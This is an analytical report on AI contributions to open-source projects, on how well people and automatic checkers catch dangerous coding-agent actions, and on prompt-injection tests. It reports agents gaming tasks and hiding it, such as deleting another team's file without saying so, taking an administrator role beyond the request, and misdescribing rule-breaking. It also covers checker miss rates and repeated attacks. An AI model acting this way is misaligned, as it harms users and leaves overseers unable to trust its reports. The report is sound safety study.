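People often defend a ban with several reasons at once, and these would not all survive an improvement in the technology.

| Reason for exclusion | The objection | Would a more capable model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The work contains mistakes that are hard to spot | Mostly |
| Reviewers' time | Every submission needs a person's attention | Partly, unless the number of submissions grows faster |
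| Legal provenance | Nobody can show where the work came from or who owns it | No, this depends on training data and the law |
| Accountability | A model can't answer for the result | No, but a person can take responsibility |
| Human skill | People don't learn from work they hand over | No, and it may get worse |
| Principle | The work should be human, or the AI industry acts wrongly | No, though companies could change their conduct |

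The agencies limit AI to low-risk tasks mainly because of the risk of error, along with the danger of attack. The best-known kind of professional list of restricted tasks also rests mainly on the risk of error. In October 2025 the judiciary of England and Wales advised judges against using AI for legal research and legal analysis, but accepted it for jobs such as summarizing documents. It said that the tools are a poor way to find information a judge can't check, and that public chatbots don't reason convincingly about law. Both objections are about performance and weaken as models improve. Even a brilliant model wouldn't answer the separate objection that a person is entitled to have a human judge decide their case.

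There is already some evidence that AI's errors are becoming a weaker reason to keep it out of some tasks. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests to his terminal software involve AI. The early AI-written fixes he saw treated symptoms and weren't worth merging. He writes that over the past year they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but QEMU's developers also gave improvement in AI's work as their reason for reconsidering their ban.

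The QEMU developer Peter Maydell points out that comments and documentation ideally record what the programmers meant the software to do. A model that writes them from the code can describe only what the code does, including any mistakes. Better models may not fix this, because they can't recover an intention that nobody wrote down.

How much time reviewers will need is harder to predict. A better model writes fewer bad patches, but it also makes patches easier to produce, and someone still has to review each one. Models could do more of the reviewing too, but a project would then have to decide whether to trust them to accept changes, and again who is responsible for the result.

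Accountability by itself is a weak reason for a ban, because the kernel's rule holds people accountable without one. It is a stronger reason when the person who signs off on the work doesn't understand it. Hora and Robbes quote a rule from the terminal program Ghostty that people shouldn't contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI's help. This excludes some people who use AI, but not those who understand their changes.

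The argument from skill grows stronger as models improve. If an agent's first attempt is usually good, newcomers have less reason to struggle through the code, and fewer of them will come to understand it. Bennée expects QEMU to keep needing engineers who know its history and architecture. Maintainers who bet on needing fewer such engineers would be taking a risk, because they can't quickly replace experienced reviewers if they turn out to be wrong.

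Changing how AI models are trained would answer only some principled objections. A company could address one of Gentoo's complaints by training a model only on material it had permission to use. No such change would satisfy the maintainers of copyparty, which describes itself as "100% organic, free-range, human-written software", because their objection doesn't depend on a prediction about quality that evidence could disprove.

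### The case against bans

Critics reply first that maintainers can't enforce a ban. The kernel's experience with a much milder rule suggests they are right. Contributors were supposed to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN, which found the tag on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes made during the development of one version, or about 10 percent. Dave Airlie, a senior kernel developer, guessed that some 90 percent of contributors now use language models. The first figure is a share of changes and the second a share of people, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many contributors broke the rule, but LWN considers the true share of AI-assisted work to be much higher than 10 percent.

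Some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash. In October 2026 the kernel's senior developers agreed to drop the tag. A ban would give people a stronger reason to hide their use of AI, and reviewers would lose information that could help them decide how closely to read a patch. QEMU's old policy was to refuse anything its developers even suspected of containing AI output, which also put honest people at risk if their writing resembled it.

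How much hidden violations matter depends on the reason for the ban. If a project fears copied code, even a few leave it with the legal risk it wanted to avoid. If it wants newcomers to learn, the ban still works for everyone who chooses to obey it. During the kernel's discussion, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. Arnd Bergmann replied that the tag would help him decide whom to spend time helping, which reflects the same idea that review is an investment in people.

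Torvalds rejects restrictions on AI altogether. He compared them to forbidding compilers or text editors, and said that he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. The comparison works for concerns about skill, since programmers have handed work to software for decades. But an AI tool, unlike a text editor, can insert passages from strangers' copyrighted code or send a project 120 bug reports in a few minutes, so the comparison is less convincing on those points.

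*What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026) likewise treats human accountability as more important than banning particular tools. Brooks writes for Red Hat, a software company that sells AI products and so has an interest in the answer.

The remaining drawback of a ban is that useful work never gets done. De Icaza used to receive a steady stream of bug reports and fix them when he had a free evening. Now the people who find a problem can often send him a workable patch. If a project with few maintainers refuses AI-written fixes, some bugs may never be fixed. According to Hora and Robbes, some maintainers have gone further than a ban and stopped accepting pull requests from anyone, which also turns away careful human programmers.

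### How QEMU narrowed its ban

QEMU's developers eventually tried to accept some AI-written code while keeping the legal protection their ban had given them. Bonzini (May 2026) argued in *docs/devel* that a complete ban had been easy to defend when AI output was rarely usable, but had become harder to justify. Projects that accepted AI-written code hadn't run into serious legal trouble. There was still a risk, because courts hadn't settled what happens when a model accidentally reproduces copyrighted code. A group of individual developers also lacks a company's lawyers, and even a baseless dispute would distract them for a long time.

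He didn't think closer review would solve the problem, so he proposed allowing AI only where the project could easily remove copied material later: tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Core code, which other parts of the program depend on, would stay off limits unless a maintainer agreed in advance. This applies the idea of a blast radius to legal risk, since a project can remove a test that turns out to contain copied code far more easily than a component that five years of later work depends on.

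Maydell thought the exception was inconsistent. He argued that a maintainer may reasonably volunteer to review more, but copied code would harm the whole project, so one person shouldn't be able to waive that limit. Another developer, Michael Tsirkin, answered that a maintainer might recognize code so specific to QEMU that the model could hardly have copied it.

They also disagreed about documentation. RedMonk found that projects with strict rules for code often make an exception for documentation, presumably because a mistake there can't crash anything. Maydell was least enthusiastic about this part of the proposal. Programmers can compile and test code, but for documentation, he wrote, "the only guardrails are human eyeballs". Tsirkin welcomed the help AI could give non-native English speakers.

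In December QEMU relaxed its ban on AI-written code, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Contributors may now submit such code if they label it and take responsibility for it. The new rules allow only people to open pull requests, file bug reports, comment or write to the mailing list, though AI may correct the grammar of what a person wrote. Large AI-written changes are still excluded for now because QEMU's developers haven't agreed on how to handle them.

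## Do people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Human approval works as a safeguard only if the person asked notices when something is wrong. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it tested whether people do, and its testers did badly. But Anthropic makes the automatic checker they were compared with, and the test differed from ordinary work in several ways.

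### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in a test environment rather than on the testers' own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

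The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

People also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer many requests stop paying attention to them. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so 50 is not an extreme number.

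Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If the timing wasn't random, the late commands may have gone mostly to people who clicked quickly and so reached 50 prompts sooner.

### What the person added to the checker

Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

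| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the checker for each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The checker alone stopped 89.0 percent, so having the person answer every prompt would have added about half a percentage point.

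A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the checker missed, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. They refused 14.6 percent of the commands the checker blocked but only 5.2 percent (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

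A person may still be useful alongside a checker. The testers in Anthropic's trial had to answer routine prompts as well as the dangerous one, and someone who sees three requests a day may read them more carefully than someone who sees a hundred. Anthropic didn't test people who review only a few important actions.

### How the test differed from real work

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A command that erases a home directory is alarming on a laptop that holds years of work, but much less so in a test environment that someone else set up, where a tester could reasonably have assumed that nothing mattered. The testers also wouldn't have to explain a lost database to an employer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information, seems to vary with accountability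 as well as with the task and the interface.

It is also unclear how well the testers could understand the commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but the caption on its chart, as reproduced by Willison (2026), calls them "paid developers". People who test software for a living may not know what a shell command will do.

Other features of the trial should have made the danger easier to spot. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look routine. Every tester also encountered one within a single session, while a developer might go months without one.

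The choice of commands may have helped the checker more than the people. Anthropic wrote the checker's rules, so it knew which kinds of commands they covered. It doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, most of the 937 blocks repeated the same correct decisions, and another set of commands could have given a very different result. The trial would be more convincing if an outside group had chosen the commands.

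The checker would probably still have done better than the testers without these weaknesses. Even if real stakes had made the testers three times as likely to refuse, they would have caught about 41 percent of the commands, less than half the checker's rate. The trial is good evidence that people catch few dangerous commands when they answer ordinary prompts throughout a long coding session. It is much weaker evidence about how large the gap would be on real projects, and it didn't cover payments or email.

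### Why people approve 97 percent of requests

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's article on auto mode reported an earlier figure of 93 percent. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are harmless. If only 3 requests in 100 deserve a refusal, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 97 percent of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, approved 99 percent of the requests in the company's illustrative sample. To tell whether people are careless, researchers have to know which requests were bad, as they did in the trial.

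Users refuse 3 percent of all prompts in ordinary work, and testers late in a session refused about 5 percent of clearly dangerous ones. These were different people in different settings, but the figures are more worrying together because the gap should have been much wider if the testers had been reading the commands.

Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents for approval. But a plan is easier to judge, because it describes the work in ordinary language and the user knows what they wanted. Users presumably reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because they see a danger. The rejection rate therefore shows that people will consider whether a plan fits their goals, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

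*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they had stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a poor approach (54 percent) or changed more than they asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some difference is to be expected, since such commands are less common than misunderstandings.

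### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company.

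Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode leads to serious harm. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, they flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

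Users also chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to a production database. Even in manual mode, a person did not see every action, because many users had written rules that skip some prompts. Finally, the grading model may have misjudged what a user had asked for. The comparison is consistent with the trial, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

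### What agent users say they do

Independent surveys also suggest that many people approve actions without much thought. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 percent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or other outside services.

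Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without a close look. The figure for the others was 67 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Careful code review offers little protection here because it doesn't reveal the agent's other actions.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, against 43 percent of those who hadn't). Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear more such stories and approve more requests, and the difference remained. Developers of systems whose failure could physically injure someone also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully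 than other developers did.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

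In the same survey, 77 percent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but Anthropic's testers caught only one in seven clearly dangerous commands, fewer than they should have if people reliably did this. The artificial setting may explain some of the difference, but people may also overestimate how alert they are.

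### Feeling careful and being careful

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's confidence with their results in a laboratory study. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six small programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the supplied checks, so participants could see that something was wrong. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

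Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and about 6 minutes on those where they didn't. Time spent may therefore be a better sign of real review than confidence.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, and once in 11 attempts when a correctly done task came in between. These numbers are small, but one good result may be enough to make people relax again.

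These participants were judging finished code, which is a different job from approving an action. Something similar happens on GitHub. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half, and by the end they left about a fifth fewer comments per review. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But they may have been right to trust the agents more, because the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no measure of its quality.

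People also do badly when the agent itself misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed the deception, and technical experts sometimes did worse than others. An approval prompt that relies on the agent's own description of its actions can mislead people in the same way.

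*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. The most important cases are rare events that require skill and close familiarity with the work, and someone who mostly watches an agent has little chance to maintain either. If that is right, training people once and then leaving them to approve requests won't be enough.

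### When the prompt hides the danger

Some approvals that look careless may have been impossible to get right, because the prompt didn't show what the command would do. In most commercial products, an approval prompt shows only the raw command on a single line, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same short command in two workspaces, and it is safe in one but harmful in the other, so even a rested expert couldn't tell from the prompt alone whether to approve it.

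*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned the approval prompts off or allowed everything, so actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information, for example about what a setup script would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

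Better approval prompts seem to help. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, adding only the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient, to a short prompt raised refusals of unsafe actions by about 12 percentage points, and the fullest prompt raised them further.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested plain-language prompts on people who don't work in software and who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of these and allowed 94 percent of the actions the user needed. Some of the overreach was minor. Most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome, but only about a fifth allowed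 a public post announcing that the user was traveling.

Showing people fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions in this study. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the group that answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

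A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

Across these experiments, the share of problems that people caught varied widely:

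| Study | What people judged | How often something was wrong | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding agent's commands | Once per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 2 tasks in 6, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | Office actions | 6 actions in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, every action approved | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
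| Hossain and colleagues, full prompt | Office actions | 6 actions in 12 | 76% |

The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but people did best when problems were common and the request made the consequences clear. A company can make its approval requests clearer, but dangerous ones will still be uncommon in real work, so the higher figures probably overstate how well people would do there.

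### A trial that could settle it

A randomized trial of developers working on their own projects for several weeks would provide the missing evidence. One group would get ordinary prompts for every action, and another would rely on an automatic checker alone. A third would use the checker but also approve the few actions that are hard to undo. Its prompts would show the user's original instruction and the action's likely effect. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the flagged-session comparison, which is that users chose their own mode.

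The researchers could plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and make sure nothing ran if the developer approved one. These requests would have to be rare, or developers would start looking for them. An outside group should choose them and include some that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. The researchers should also count how often people refuse harmless requests, because someone who refused everything would catch every dangerous command.

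In such a trial, with one planted request per person, about 100 developers in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 14 percent from one of 30 percent. Comparing the amount of real damage would take far more people, because serious accidents are rare.

Further groups could separate the effect of fewer prompts from that of clearer ones. Companies can already show far fewer prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox removed 84 percent of its prompts. If developers who saw only a few clear requests a day still approved most of the dangerous ones, companies should stop counting human approval as protection against them, even if they keep it to establish who is responsible. If developers refused most of them, the poor result in Anthropic's trial would mainly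 reflect the number and poor quality of the requests in current products.

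## Can models and automatic checkers be trusted to stay within limits?

If people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, safety depends more on the agent and on the software that checks it. Researchers test separately whether an agent falls for prompt injection, whether it oversteps its limits with no outsider involved, and whether a checker stops the harmful action in either case. A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

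### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its own rules), using methods that change after every failure. The original papers on most of these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, and a group of 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes beat all 12.

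Willison concluded from this that a fixed list of example attacks is almost useless for testing a defense. Developers can tune a defense to stop the listed attacks, but a real attacker sees what failed and tries something else.

Newer models have done much better against human attackers, though none has been perfect. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. About 3 percent succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

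### The July 2026 test

Anthropic commissioned the most striking recent result from a company called Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as they stood on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them hidden from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic published the rates, from which the counts below follow:

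| Setup | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with checks bypassed | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The second row matters most for judging auto mode. With no checker running, the Claude models already resisted all but about two attacks, so the checker had almost nothing left to stop. The zeros are therefore very weak evidence that the checker works, though they are good evidence that the models resist attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70 percent, but the sandbox may account for some of that reduction, because full access removes both the sandbox and Auto-review.

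Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test. That was fair, since every model faced attacks it hadn't seen, but nobody adjusted the attacks to get past the newer models or auto mode. By the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, this was the easier kind of test. The test also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection and left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

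Later results give less support to the idea that the problem is solved. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays OpenAI's own October figure for a newer model, which means about 2.9 percent of the attacks succeeded. This can't be treated as half the July rate, because companies test in different ways. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 on one kind of connection, using attacks it already knew. Anthropic had tested its own model on four kinds of use, against an attacker that rewrites its approach as it goes.

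Gray Swan ran the same attacks on many companies' models and published the results in December 2026. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives each model's chance of being hijacked across 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3 and 2.5 percent, with the Claude models close behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, did far worse, at 64.7 and 94.3 percent. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper downloadable model may therefore lose most of the resistance the July test measured.

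### What zero successes can show

The true success rate may be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent, because any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent.

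But the attempts weren't independent, since Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. If a model recognizes a planted instruction as suspicious on the first run, it will probably do so on the other nine. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information, so the sample is only 72 scenarios and the same formula gives a bound of about 4 percent, ten times as high. The right bound for each model is somewhere between the two, depending on how much its behavior varies from run to run. Testing three Claude models doesn't lower the bound much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios.

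Research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that even a large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times. Buyers comparing security tests should ask how many distinct scenarios each test covered before they look at the number of attempts.

The same uncertainty affects the result for Codex. Its 42 successful attacks could have come from as few as five scenarios that worked nearly every time, which would give OpenAI a few specific weaknesses to fix. They could also have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, which would mean that more than half of the scenarios can work if an attacker keeps trying.

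Small rates matter because attackers can try again. An attack that fails 99 percent of the time fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance that it works at least once. The table applies the same calculation to the two bounds from the July test:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
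| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99% |

Real attempts are not fully independent, so the chance of at least one success tends to rise more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on one older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. Independent attempts at the same starting rate would have reached 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. The measured rates were lower probably because some attacks almost never work on a given model, however often they are repeated. Even so, an attacker who sends emails automatically can very cheaply make the 100 attempts that raised the success rate from under 5 percent to 63 percent.

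Neither upper bound covers a new kind of attack, because both apply only if future attacks resemble the 72 that Trajectory Labs wrote. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't remove that limit.

### How often agents overstep on their own

The best public comparison of how models overstep their limits unprompted is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without properly doing the job. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, defeats the purpose of its task or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another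 team was using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack in July, cheated in about one in seven runs here. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8 to 19.5 percent of runs, although two of them led Gray Swan's prompt injection test. A company can't assume that a model that resists attacks from outsiders will also keep to its own task.

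The ranking near the top is uncertain because the test has only 25 scenarios. Opus 5.5's cheating rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8 percent, so a different choice of scenarios could easily reorder the best models. A different choice probably wouldn't close the gap between the best models and those that cheat in half their runs. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private testing to AI developers.

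British government tests found more cheating among slightly older models. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on tasks that involve finding hidden text while staying within set limits. GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the limits in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. Agents may be more likely to take shortcuts in hard hacking exercises like these than in office work. But the behavior also occurs outside sealed test systems. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents in a UK evaluation had taken unauthorized actions online.

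Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke a rule is a poor safeguard. When UK AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An activity log kept by software outside the model doesn't depend on how the model describes its actions.

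Telling the agent the rules in advance works better, but agents still sometimes break them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security exercises with three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33 percent of runs when nobody had told them not to. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more when told not to. Written rules worked much better in Pochampally's office scenarios, where the models had little to gain by ignoring them, than in the security exercises, where a forbidden shortcut could be the easiest way to finish.

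### Taking more access than the task needs

An agent may overstep by using a powerful login when a weaker one would do. Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The role would have allowed the person to read the bills, but auto mode blocked it because it went far beyond the request.

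Most evidence about how common this is comes from users' complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness, the largest category, appears in 43.4 percent of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2 percent, unauthorized access in 6.6 percent and misuse of credentials in 1.4 percent.

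These are shares of complaints, and nobody has verified the incidents or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The figures for access and credentials may also be too low, because a user notices at once when an agent deletes a folder but may never find out that it used an administrator's login to do an ordinary job. Measuring this would require giving agents tasks with both a narrow and a broad credential available and recording which one they used.

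### When every agent stays within its task

Limits on individual agents can also leave dangerous gaps between them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No design could do both, so the agents had to choose between patients' safety and the budget.

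Teams of agents usually chose less safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave on another task.

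The sepsis gap came mostly from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. In the statistical analysis, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. This explanation fit the news task much less well.

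This is close to the opposite of overstepping. The agents kept to their assigned parts, as a manager might want, but nobody took charge of the whole. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the complete system and could change any file. Giving one agent broader authority made the result safer, which complicates the case for applying least privilege to each agent separately. That agent's access was still limited to the project's own files, so a company could give one agent this role without giving it production credentials.

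Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, so adding a second model as a reviewer does not guarantee better results. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treated the single agent's choice as correct, although a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree.

### How much the checkers miss

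Auto mode's checker examines each action more specifically than those reviewers did, and Anthropic has measured the checker's mistakes in two ways. In the trial with paid testers, the checker missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. For the other measurement, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the checker, along with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had not seen. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12 percent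 to 7 percent.

The improvement on unseen attacks is the most encouraging result, because it means the changes also work beyond the examples Anthropic studied. The 7 percent figure is slightly too low as a miss rate for new attacks, since it includes the ones Anthropic had studied. If the checker had also missed 12 percent of the unseen attacks at first, the changes would have cut that rate to just under 8 percent.

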